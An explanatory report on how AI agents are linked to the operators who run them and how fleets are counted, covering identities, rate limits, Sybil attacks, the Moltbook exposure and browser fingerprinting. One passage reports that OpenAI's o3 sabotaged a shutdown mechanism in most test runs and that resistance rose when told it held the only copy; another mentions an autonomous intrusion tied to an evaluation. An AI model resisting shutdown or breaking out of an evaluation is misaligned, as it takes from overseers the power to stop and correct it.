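# Linking AI Agents to the Operator Who Runs Them, and Counting Them

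## What is an operator's fleet, and what exactly is being counted?

An AI agent is a language model combined with a control loop and tools, so that it can browse websites, send messages, write code or make purchases on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and controls its goals, tools and accounts. An operator's fleet is all the agents that the operator runs over a stated period. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a fleet can grow from one agent to thousands without new staff or offices, and each copy can look to outsiders like a separate customer, correspondent or voter. Anyone who deals with these agents may want to know which of them belong together, who runs them, and how many there are. The number depends heavily on whether one counts accounts, keys, sessions or running copies. All of these are reasonable units, but for the same fleet the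 totals can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### The chain from a person to a click

Suppose a furniture shop wants to track a rival's prices. An employee opens an account with a vendor, a company that hosts a language model and lets customers use it over the internet. From that account she creates API keys, secret strings that the shop's software sends with every request so that the vendor knows whom to bill. She also sets up a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into clicks, keystrokes and tool calls. When the harness starts work, it opens an instance, which is one running copy of the agent with its own context (the text the model is currently working from). The model returns an instruction to open the page for oak tables, and the harness carries it out in a browser. The rival's web server then receives a page request from some network address, perhaps under a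 customer account that the shop registered for the purpose.

An identity is any name, account, key or credential under which an agent appears to others. The vendor account, the key and the customer account on the rival's site are all identities. A session is one continuous run of interaction, as a website or a vendor records it. The website's sessions need not match the vendor's, since an agent may visit twenty shops during one vendor session or use several vendor sessions during one shop visit.

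Nobody outside the furniture shop can see the whole chain. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace agents, describes what the vendor and the rival can each see. The vendor logs the input, output, time, session and account of every model call, but it can't see what the agent does next or any rewriting the operator's software does before the call. The rival sees page requests and network addresses, which don't identify the vendor or the account. If the operator runs the model on its own hardware, there is no vendor log.

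Sources use terms differently, which can lead a reader to miscount. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the guide to a service that runs agents in managed infrastructure, defines an "agent" as a stored configuration of a model, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and a set of tools. A developer creates this configuration once, and each session that refers to it is a separate running instance, so a firm with one agent in this sense may have thousands of instances running.

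Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define an instance as a context window together with the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. Regenerating a response creates another instance. Their "deployer", an organisation such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs AI systems for users, is a vendor and not an operator. They also point out that existing identities are too coarse to pick out instances. A user account only distinguishes one user from another, and an API token usually identifies a user or a device, and only at one service.

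### Linking, attribution and counting

Linking means deciding that two identities or sessions belong to the same operator, without necessarily knowing who that is. Attribution means naming the account or operator responsible for an observed agent. Counting means finding how many of some unit a fleet contains. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A forum moderator may be sure that forty accounts have one owner without knowing who the owner is, and a court may have the owner's name and address without knowing whether those forty are all of the owner's accounts or only a small fraction.

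Someone harmed by an agent needs attribution, and the size of the fleet hardly matters to them. Chocron and colleagues give the examples of a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of people, each of whom sees only one persona, and a misconfigured price monitor that overwhelms another company's servers. A vendor that could find the responsible account could warn its holder, slow the agent down or cut it off, and an authority could use legal process to obtain the holder's details.

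Even technically capable victims struggle with this. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an autonomous intrusion into its systems while OpenAI was separately investigating an anomaly in one of its own evaluations. Because nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI, the companies learned that they were investigating the same event only when the two investigations connected. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, similarly states that investigators have to establish which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. The report concluded that it was too early to tell whether the proposed schemes for agent identity would work at scale.

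A vendor that suspends an account for breaking its terms needs linking to find the operator's other accounts, or the operator will carry on under those. A regulator who wants to measure how much agent activity there is, and how few operators control it, needs counts, and needs every operator to count the same thing.

A platform that allots votes or reputation also needs to link agents to their operators. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026, let agents post, vote and earn karma points, and advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found its database open to anyone, and *Hacking Moltbook*, the firm's report, says the records listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. If each agent gets one vote, a person with 88 agents has 88 times the voting power of a person with one.

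Both figures count database records, though, not running agents. Wiz found that a simple loop could register agents by the million, and that the site could not tell an agent from a person with a script, so the 1.5 million agent records are not a count of actual agents. The 17,000 are owner records, and Wiz's account doesn't rule out one person holding several. The average also doesn't show how the agents were distributed. It would be the same if a few owners had enormous fleets as if all 17,000 had 88 agents each.

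### A fleet whose operator reported its size

Outsiders rarely have a true figure to check a count against. An exception came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about whether the equations of fluid motion can lead to infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents running at the same time found the solution. OpenAI was both operator and vendor, so it could see every link of the chain, and the figure is public because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

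The figure is only an order of magnitude, and it counts agents running concurrently in one group. OpenAI had divided its agents into groups of varying size and gave each a different version of the problem. The only other group size it published was nearly 100 agents, which spent about 50 hours on a related question, the Euler equations. Partway through, OpenAI also moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The number of agents that worked on the problem at some point in the 88 hours must be at least as large as the concurrent figure, and may be much larger.

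OpenAI's totals for the work also do not show how many agents were running. The Navier–Stokes effort used 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model generates. That is roughly 410,000 tokens per second over 88 hours, or 41 per second for each agent if 10,000 agents ran throughout and produced all of it. But 5,000 agents at 82 tokens per second would have produced the same total, so someone with only the usage figures, as on a bill, could not tell the two fleets apart.

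During the run, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model and continued to treat them as the same agents. That seems sensible for a progress report, but a safety auditor counting the agents that ran on each version would have to count some of them twice.

### One agent or eighteen?

OpenAI could state a number because it had already decided what to call an agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, asks how to decide what counts as an agent when no single company is in charge. It imagines a householder in 2030 who accepts an offer from a Claude app to speed up a slow home connection. The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on GPT-7, while small open-source Qwen agents probe nearby wireless routers and use a crowd-sourced mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, two FBI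 agents visit because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. One of the AI systems involved had authorised the connection under the name of a particular build of Claude that nobody now claims, and the Qwen instances no longer exist.

The original Claude and its seventeen copies could be counted as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. For Arbel and colleagues, the answer depends on the purpose of the count. They call it thin identity to tie every action of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. They call it thick identity to sort AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with stable, coherent goals.

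Thin identity is enough for much of liability law. A court deciding whether the householder, someone at MeshBoost or a stranger should pay must know whose agent authorised the connection, and whether that person was careless or malicious. It does not have to know whether eighteen Claudes are one agent. The article compares this to know-your-customer rules, under which banks tie transactions to identifiable people. Similarly, a regulator who licenses medical agents has to be able to trace each one to a licensed provider. Investigators must still tell different operators' agents apart, or they will blame the wrong person, but they don't have to distinguish between agents run by the same operator.

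Even that is difficult. Starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity or forming a shell company, so a wrongdoer can put any number of instances between himself and the act. Honest operators also have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because they could face legal claims over agents traced to them.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity will still often fall short. Some operators will be abroad, dead, penniless or impossible to find, but Arbel and colleagues worry more about operators who are present, solvent and careful. If a supermarket employee goes on a murderous rampage, the supermarket usually did not order it and had no practical way to prevent it, and the law deters such crimes by punishing the employee. An agent likewise makes countless decisions that its operator never reviews, since delegation would otherwise be pointless, and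 its goals come from a mix of training, system prompts and user requests that no one person controls. In their view, making the operator pay deters little when the operator could not reasonably have prevented the harm. The law would then need sanctions that affect the agent itself, such as confiscating resources it needs for its goals, and would have to apply them to the right agent.

One illustration uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna does not restrain Betty. If the twins are happy so long as either of them prospers, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on. On this view, the law should treat indifferent twins as two agents and devoted twins as one. The correct count then depends on how the agents' goals relate, which nobody can reliably tell from the software. Copies may share a goal or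 compete. An operator may replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ends.

Evidence on how models treat their copies is limited. Palisade Research, whose experiments Arbel and colleagues cite, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a line saying that the computer held the only copy of the model, resistance rose in the models that had already resisted shutdown. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies. Palisade described the effect as consistent but comparatively small, and a model might react to the line for other reasons, such as the shutdown sounding more consequential.

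Many legal scholars reject the idea that law should address agents. Jack Balkin holds that law should decide how to divide rights and duties among the people involved when a machine does good or harm, and Ryan Calo sees little gain in pretending that today's robots have intentions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

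The case of the careful operator also has an economic reply. If operators must pay for every harm, careful or not, they have a reason to run fewer agents, give them narrower permissions and buy insurance, even where no supervision would have caught the particular act. This incentive doesn't work on an operator who has no money or is out of reach, and for those operators Arbel and colleagues have the stronger argument.

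Their own remedy has a different gap, because they do not show that a penalty would deter a deployed agent. To the objection that they treat software as human, they reply that their argument depends only on behaviour: an agent that adapts to obstacles and costs will adapt to legal penalties. Their evidence is the general adaptability of current agents and an online simulation that readers can try. A penalty also requires that the agent have something to lose, so they propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation, to hold assets that AI systems manage. Until something like it exists, the useful task for the law is tying agents to people.

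That task gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, accepts the principle behind AB 316 but points out that it removes an excuse without identifying a defendant. If one company's agent passes a job to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's, no person chose that combination, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault unless someone logged each handoff. She wants mandatory logs at every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent. Both are forms of thin identity. However, she would tie each agent to its developer, while an injured party will often want to identify the operator.

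### One firm, several correct counts

Suppose a firm has three accounts with a vendor, 40 API keys across them, and 600 sessions a day, and the lead agent in each session hands parts of its job to four sub-agents. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's documentation shows how such layers nest in practice.

At Anthropic the top-level account is an organisation, and according to Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* one email address can create only one. A firm with three email addresses can therefore create three organisations, and the rule doesn't link them. An organisation can have up to 100 workspaces, and Anthropic's *Workspaces* specifies that each key works in only one. Forty keys might belong to forty projects, or to a few projects whose engineers each made several keys. A key may start anywhere from zero to hundreds of sessions in a day.

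Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains that the sub-agents in a session share files and stored credentials but keep separate conversation histories. Each is therefore a separate instance, and the firm runs 600 × 5 = 3,000 instances a day. A session can hold up to 25 sub-agent threads at a time, not counting the threads of larger programmed workflows. With 25 sub-agents in every session, the firm would run 15,600 instances a day in the same 600 sessions.

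The same daily total can produce different numbers of instances at once, depending on the firm's schedule. If sessions start evenly around the clock and last half an hour each, the average number in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the duration: 25 per hour × 0.5 hours = 12.5 sessions, or about 63 instances. If the firm instead starts the whole day's work at nine in the morning, it has 3,000 instances at once. OpenAI's 10,000 is also a concurrent figure, so the fair comparison is with 63 or 3,000.

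Shared memory also complicates the count. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which are collections of text documents that outlast any one session. A developer can attach the same store to many sessions, and changes made in one session appear in the others. A sub-agent that discovers a supplier's price rise can record it for a session that starts five minutes later and has never exchanged a message with it. Chan and colleagues would count separate instances here, although they note that their basic definition does not account for memory.

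3,000 instances with one employer's instructions and a common memory look much like a single agent under the goal-based test of Arbel and colleagues. But each memory store belongs to one workspace, so a firm with three accounts has at least three memories unless its own software copies between them. And if the firm sets some agents to check the work of others, their goals may differ enough for the test to count them as separate agents.

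| Question | Unit | Answer for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable if an agent does damage? | Operator | 1 |
| How many votes should it have where each party gets one? | Operator | 1 |
| How many accounts must the vendor suspend to stop it? | Vendor account | 3 |
| How many credentials must it replace if all of them leak? | API key | 40 |
| How many transcripts might an investigator have to search for one day? | Session, with sub-agent threads | 600 sessions holding 3,000 threads |
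| How much is running at an average moment? | Concurrent instance | About 63, if work is spread evenly |
| How many agents are there for a penalty aimed at agents? | Agent in the thick sense | Unsettled: 1, 3 and 3,000 are all arguable |

The owner of a website that the agents visit can't see any of these numbers. If the firm's software has registered 200 customer accounts there, the owner sees 200 customers, a figure that appears nowhere in the vendor's records.

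## Do accounts and rate limits cap the size of a fleet?

A rate limit caps how many requests an identity may make in a given time, but not how many agents can use that identity. Vendors impose limits mainly to share out capacity and discourage abuse. Limits also have some value as evidence, because an operator who wants to make more requests than one identity is allowed has to get more identities. How many an operator can get depends on what each one costs, which is close to nothing on some services.

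### How a rate limit works

A common method is the token bucket, which Anthropic's developer guide *Rate limits* says the Claude API uses. Tokens here are permits to make a request, not the word fragments that a model generates, so "permits" is clearer. Suppose a service allows each identity 50 requests a minute and lets it save up at most 10 permits.

1. The service's software gives each identity a bucket holding 10 permits.
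2. It adds a permit every 1.2 seconds and discards any that would take the bucket above 10.
3. When a request arrives and the bucket holds a permit, the software removes the permit and serves the request.
4. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses the request, usually with the error code 429.

An identity that has been idle can therefore send 10 requests at once, and then one every 1.2 seconds. Over *t* minutes it can send at most 10 + 50*t* requests. The saved permits add little to the total over an hour (3,010 requests instead of 3,000) but a lot over a few seconds. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which leaves little room for bursts.

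Language model vendors apply several such limits at once. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, and refuses a request that would exceed any of the three limits. It also limits how fast usage can grow, allowing an organisation to go only one step above its recent peak each minute. OpenAI advises customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes six steps, or an hour and a half. A firm that starts 3,000 instances at the same time could hit a limit on growth even if its usual traffic is well within its allowance.

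### What vendors attach the limit to

A service can attach a bucket to anything it can recognise, such as an API key, an account, an organisation, a payment card or an IP address (the network address a request comes from). To get a second allowance, an operator has to duplicate whatever the bucket is attached to. Creating a new key takes a few clicks, so a limit on keys alone would be easy to get around. IP addresses don't identify operators reliably, since an office full of unrelated people can share one and a single operator can rent thousands. Payment cards take more effort to duplicate, though a company can hold many.

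Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in Mistral's *Usage limits*, the French vendor Mistral all set their limits at some level above the key.

| Vendor | Level of the limit | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Organisation, with optional lower limits for each workspace | Usage history and account standing |
| OpenAI | Organisation and project, not individual user | Total credit purchases |
| Google (Gemini API) | Project | Total spending on the linked billing account, plus a waiting period |
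| Mistral | Workspace | Usage tier |

An operator can't raise its limit at Anthropic by dividing its organisation into workspaces, because the organisation's limit applies whatever the workspace limits add up to. At Google, each project has its own quota, according to a reply in the developer-forum thread *Are the Gemini API limits per project/account or per key?*, which recommends separate projects to anyone who needs different limits for different uses. If so, one account holder could have several quotas without a second name or card.

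None of the four ties its request limit to a card or an IP address. *Rate limits and quotas*, from Google's app development platform Firebase, states that a project's limit covers every application and IP address that uses the project. Payment affects the limits indirectly, through the tiers.

One organisation on Anthropic's standard tiers can send between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2. In the managed agent service, it can also make 300 requests a minute to create sessions and other things. If it used them all for sessions, it could start 432,000 a day (300 × 60 × 24). Of the limits in these documents, this is the closest to a direct cap on instances, and few operators would come near it.

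A fleet reaches the limit on output tokens sooner. The highest standard tier allows 800,000 a minute for Fable 5.2. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes fleet had 10,000 agents throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second. At that speed, about 325 agents writing without pause would use up the allowance, but 6,500 could run if each wrote for only three seconds a minute and spent the rest waiting for web pages. The limit therefore caps the fleet's total output, and the number of agents it allows depends on how much each one writes. Larger customers can also negotiate higher limits.

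### What traffic above the limit reveals

If a service limits each identity to *r* requests a minute, an operator linked to *T* requests a minute is using at least *T*/*r* identities. For example, 30,000 requests a minute under a limit of 50 takes at least 600 identities.

Saved permits are one of several things that can throw off the calculation. If each bucket holds 50 permits and refills at 50 a minute, an identity can send 100 requests in its first minute, so 30,000 requests in one minute would establish a minimum of only 300 identities. An operator who gets *R* requests served in *t* minutes needs at least *R*/(*b* + *rt*) identities, where *b* is the number of permits a bucket holds and *r* is the number it regains each minute. Measuring over a longer period mostly removes the problem. The same traffic sustained for an hour comes to 1,800,000 requests, which requires at least 1,800,000/3,050,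 or 591 identities when rounded up. The total must also leave out refused requests, since a single identity can send any number of those.

An investigator also has to use the right *r*. Anthropic sets a separate rate limit for each class of model. On the lowest standard tier, five classes allow 4,000 requests a minute and five allow 1,000, so one organisation using all ten can send 25,000 a minute. An investigator who set *r* at 4,000 would wrongly infer that this traffic came from at least seven organisations. Wrongly linked requests also inflate the minimum. If 10,000 of the 30,000 requests in the first example came from another operator, the minimum falls from 600 to 400.

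There is no corresponding maximum. Operators who want to avoid attention have a reason to stay well below the limit, and the same 30,000 requests a minute would require 6,000 identities if each made only five.

The 600 identities do not correspond to 600 agents either. One program can rotate through keys from 600 accounts, so that each account sends 50 requests a minute while only one instance is running. Conversely, 600 instances can share one identity if each sends a request every 12 minutes, because 600/12 = 50 requests a minute. The limit constrains identities and traffic, but an operator can divide that traffic among any number of running copies.

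### Why one party can present any number of identities

A limit on each identity would restrain operators if each operator had only one identity. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, that strangers on a network can't establish this among themselves. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence or resources meant for separate parties. Douceur's examples were peer-to-peer systems, in which people's computers store files or do calculations for one another. Someone who leaves copies of a file with three strangers is protected against losing it only if they are three different people.

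A participant in such a system sees only messages. It can get information about who sends them from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from what other participants tell it. Douceur examined what the tests and the other participants' reports could achieve without a trusted authority.

A useful test requires something that one party could not do twice at once. In one of Douceur's tests, the tester picks a random number *y*, and each identity must find *x* and *z* such that a hash of *x*, *y* and *z* joined together ends in a given number of zeros. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the puzzle can only be solved by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking an answer takes one step. If the deadline is short, each identity needs its own computing power.

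Tests like this have two weaknesses. They must be easy enough for the least powerful honest participant to pass, so a party with ρ times that participant's resources can pose as ρ participants. If the weakest machine is a phone, an operator with 10,000 times a phone's computing power can present 10,000 identities. The tester also has to test everyone at the same time, or one machine can solve the puzzle for one identity after another. Most online services admit newcomers one at a time, so a puzzle at registration slows an operator down but doesn't cap the number of identities it can create.

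Storage is a partial exception. A tester can give each identity a large, unique block of data to store and repeatedly request pieces of it, which would eventually expose a party that had only pretended to have the space. But honest participants would have to give up most of their storage to the test.

Requiring *q* existing members to vouch for each newcomer doesn't help much. Any group with *q* dishonest members, or with enough resources to pass as that many, can vouch for an unlimited number of invented newcomers. Even one weak machine can get multiple identities accepted if the members don't coordinate their tests, because it can present a different identity to each group of *q* members in turn. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, it would get 100 identities accepted.

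Douceur concluded that without an authority, separate identities are trustworthy only if everyone has nearly equal resources and tests everyone else at the same moment, which isn't feasible in a large system. By this argument, a large system needs an authority, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the authority must itself ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur gave no method for doing so. An AI vendor is an authority over its own accounts, but it still needs some way to tell whether two accounts have the same owner.

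Some designers make their systems depend on an authority without thinking much about it. For example, a service that treats each IP address as a separate party relies on the bodies that hand out addresses. Douceur pointed out that privacy features then proposed for IPv6, the newer addressing system, would remove much of this protection against one party posing as many, even if the service itself did not change.

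### The price of an identity

In practice, cost limits an operator. An operator who wants *T* requests a minute from a service that allows *r* per identity needs about *T*/*r* identities. If each identity costs *c*, the total is about *cT*/*r*. At a hypothetical price of $2 each, the 600 identities cost $1,200. The service can raise the total by lowering *r* or raising *c*, but either change also affects honest customers.

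Spending requirements raise *c* by less than they seem to. To reach Google's highest tier, a customer must have paid $1,000 and waited 30 days since the first payment. A hundred billing accounts at that tier would require $100,000 in payments, but the money buys cloud services, including model calls, so an operator who was going to spend that much on them anyway loses very little by splitting the bill. All hundred accounts can also wait out the same 30 days. The extra cost comes from things the operator would not otherwise have bought: email addresses, cards, and people or companies willing to put their names to the accounts.

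Easily obtained identities also harm everyone else. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this harm as a game. In each round, strangers meet in pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. Everyone can look up the history attached to a name, but anyone can drop a name and take a new one for free.

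If players trust newcomers fully, a player can gain by cheating and coming back under another name. Friedman and Resnick's remedy is for established players to sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it, so that a player loses at least as much by starting again as they gain by cheating. If a tenth of the players are replaced in each round, this uses up about 5% of the value that full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers bear the loss too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have changed their names. Anthropic has a mild version of the same policy. New organisations may start with lower limits than the standard ones, partly to prevent fraud, and the limits rise as they build up a history.

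An entry fee can replace the dues, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given sum matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a rich one, the average player stays for ten rounds, and cheating a cooperator gains one extra point. A fee large enough to cancel that gain for a rich player costs a poor player a hundred points. A whole stay is worth at most ten, so poor players stay away. A company with a large fleet is like the rich player, and a fee high enough to stop it might drive out most individuals first. Friedman and Resnick also proposed certificates that allow each person one identity without revealing whose it is, an idea that anonymous rate-limited credentials develop further.

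The price that would deter an operator depends on what extra identities are worth. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, calculated it for a market in which participants exchange bundles of goods without money. In a market with *n* identities, a trader who controls *k* of them can gain at most

*k* · *K* · *n*^(−1/2 + ε) + *C* · *k*/*n*,

where *K* and *C* are constants and ε is a small positive number. The first term is the gain from misreporting preferences and the second is the gain from shifting prices. If *k* identities cost at least this much, having them does not pay. Dividing by *k* shows that the necessary price per identity falls towards zero as the market grows. That is encouraging for very large markets, but it assumes that prices respond smoothly to small changes in who takes part. Votes don't work that way. The one extra identity that turns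 a minority into a majority can be worth the whole prize, so a platform that gives each identity a vote can't count on its size for protection.

### Moltbook, where a new agent cost nothing

Moltbook, the social network that advertised 1.5 million agents and had about 17,000 owner records, set no limit on registrations. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he could register a million agents in minutes. One researcher is also said to have registered about 500,000 agents, a third of the advertised total, but neither the Wiz report nor Nolan's article contains that figure.

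Nolan also quotes a professor who put the count at 770,000 agents, about half the advertised figure. The site was growing fast, so both numbers could have been accurate when first reported. But neither is a good measure of how many people or working agents were there, because one person could add a million agents in a morning.

A registration limit would have helped, but less against an operator with many IP addresses. If Moltbook had allowed one new agent a minute from each address, registering a million agents would have taken 694 days from a single address and about 17 hours from a thousand.

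Registering an agent and claiming ownership of it were separate steps. Each agent record that Wiz found held an API key for acting as the agent, a verification code from registration and a claim token for taking ownership. People claimed agents through their accounts on X, the social network, so an unclaimed agent required no X account. Wiz did not publish how many of the 1.5 million agents had been claimed. Dividing all of them by 17,000 owners may therefore count many agents that had no recorded owner, which is one reason to distrust the average of 88.

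The exposed keys weakened even the ownership records, because anyone who copied a key could post as that agent until Moltbook closed the last of the security holes on 1 February 2026. Some of the agents' private messages also contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. Anyone who read those messages could have tried to send model requests through someone else's account, using that person's rate limit and at that person's expense. *c* can therefore be zero for an operator who steals keys, even if the vendor charges for everything.

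*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how ownership was distributed. Its data, collected publicly from the site between 28 January and 26 February 2026, include 11,874 agents and 9,019 X handles. One handle had 2,328 agents linked to it, the next had four, four more had two each, and the rest in its ranking had one. The mean is 1.3 agents per handle, but the typical handle had one agent, far fewer than 88.

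Their sample can't show who was behind the 1.5 million, though. It covers less than 1% of that number, and the crawler looked for agents through the site's public feeds, where agents that registered and never posted would rarely appear. An owner with 100,000 silent agents could be missing from the data.

The handle with 2,328 agents also needs some caution. It belongs to Moltbook's creator, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the number to agents he made to maintain and test the site. But the ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion all carry this handle. He may have run all ten, or the site's data may have shown his handle by default for agents with no recorded owner. In the first case the 2,328 agents have one operator, and in the second they could have as many as 2,328. The difference also affects other results. When the researchers excluded activity linked to the system's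 own accounts, the number of posts in their comparison of coordinated posting fell from 5,479 to 2,375.

Mukherjee and colleagues kept unclaimed agents in the dataset and did not treat them as suspicious, reasoning that both claimed and unclaimed accounts can behave deceptively and that excluding either group would bias the sample. This is sensible for studying behaviour, but the dataset therefore includes some agents that nobody can link to an operator. If every handle below the top six had one agent, 11,353 agents had a linked handle and 521 had none. Those 521 could belong to anywhere from one to 521 people, some of whose handles may already be among the 9,019.

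## What do software and behavioural fingerprints identify?

Most websites have even less ownership information about visiting agents than Moltbook, whose records are patchy. But every website can see where a connection came from, how the visitor's software set it up, and what happened on the page afterwards. A fingerprint is a set of such traits that a site uses to recognise a client, which is the visitor's software. In experiments, researchers have used fingerprints to tell agent products apart almost perfectly. Fingerprints are much less reliable for identifying operators, because thousands of operators can run the same product and one operator can run several.

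### What a website can observe

The first identifier a website receives is the IP address, which shows which network a request came from. Commercial databases sort addresses into home connections, data centres and known sources of abuse. An agent on the operator's own computer uses the operator's address. A cloud agent, which runs on the servers of the company that offers it, uses whatever address that company chooses. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites they had built for the purpose. ChatGPT Agent always arrived through one network, Cloudflare's. Browser Use's cloud service arrived from 35 networks and Skyvern from 34, because both use residential proxies, which pass traffic through people's home connections. One research team was behind all of these visits, so a site that treated each network as a separate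 operator would have counted at least 35 operators instead of one.

A connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, starts with a handshake. The client first sends an unencrypted message, the ClientHello, that lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports. The lists depend mostly on the software library that makes the connection, so Firefox, Chrome and a Python script all send different ones.

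JA3 is an older way of turning this message into a short code. It hashes the TLS version, cipher suites, extensions and some encryption settings in the order the client sent them. Then Chrome began to shuffle its extensions. Sixteen extensions can go in about 21 trillion orders, each with its own JA3 hash, so a single copy of Chrome could produce a new fingerprint at almost every connection. JA4, whose launch Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* dates to September 2023, avoids the problem by sorting the lists before hashing them. Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin*, part of the manual for a web server program, gives this example:

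`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_b186095e22b6`

The part before the first underscore is readable. The client used TCP, the usual transport protocol (`t`), and TLS 1.3 (`13`). It named the site's domain (`d`), offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions, and listed HTTP/2 (`h2`) as its first choice of web protocol. The rest is two shortened hashes, one of the sorted cipher suites and one of the sorted extensions.

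Many unrelated clients share each JA4 value. Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint* notes that sorting reduces the number of distinct fingerprints among modern browsers. Cloudflare's *Signals Intelligence*, a service for website owners, shows how many networks and sites each value has appeared on. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running locally in Chrome had the same JA4 values as a person using Chrome on the same computers. ChatGPT Agent had a single value that no other tool produced.

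A few details of the handshake reflect the machine rather than the software. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that four of six agents listed one cipher first and the other two listed a different one. Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, chooses which cipher to list first based on whether the computer has hardware support for the AES cipher. An operator could therefore change an agent's fingerprint just by moving it to another server.

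Each request also carries HTTP headers, which give details such as the browser's name, the preferred language and the purpose of the request. A real browser sends them in a fixed order and keeps them consistent with one another. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, 89% of Browser Use's requests combined headers in ways that no ordinary browser does. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, usually named Edge as its browser in one header and a version of Chrome in another. Nearly every page request from an agent also had a new header order. For example, 210 requests from the Claude agent had 207 different orders. These changing orders are a strong sign that a visitor is an agent, but they don't help link visits, because an order hardly ever repeats.

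Once a page has loaded, its JavaScript can read attributes of the browser and device, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent's browser always reported a 1280 × 960 screen, 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. Fayolle and colleagues saw the same unusual screen size and core count in separate tests.

The page can also record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In a study by Wang and colleagues, people left long, irregular gaps between keystrokes and often pressed the next key before releasing the last. Agents were faster and more regular, but they differed greatly from one another in how they entered text.

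| Agent | How it enters text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reports a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V |
| Atlas and Comet | Trigger a paste without the keyboard |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field without keystrokes, unless the user asks it to type |
| Browser Use | Types, with 5.3 milliseconds between keys |
| Skyvern | Inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types those with 9.5 milliseconds between keys |
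| Manus | Types, with 1.4 milliseconds between keys, but holds each key for 53 milliseconds |

Scrolling seems to depend on how an agent reads the page. Agents that work from the page's code can jump straight to the element they want, while agents that work from screenshots tend to scroll in short bursts and look again. In all seven products, the mouse pointer jumped directly to each click, without the continuous path a person's hand makes.

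### How well each layer separates products

Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. Suppose a test contains 200 Manus sessions, and a classifier labels 180 sessions as Manus, of which 150 really are. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 150/180 = 0.83. Its recall, the share of Manus sessions it found, is 150/200 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean:

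F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.79.

A perfect classifier scores 1. With several products, researchers often report the macro F1, the plain average of the products' scores.

F1 depends on how common each product is in the test. A classifier might recognise 99% of Manus sessions and wrongly label 1% of all other sessions as Manus. If one session in eight is from Manus, 93% of its Manus labels are correct. On a live site where only one session in 1,000 is from Manus, 9% of them are correct.

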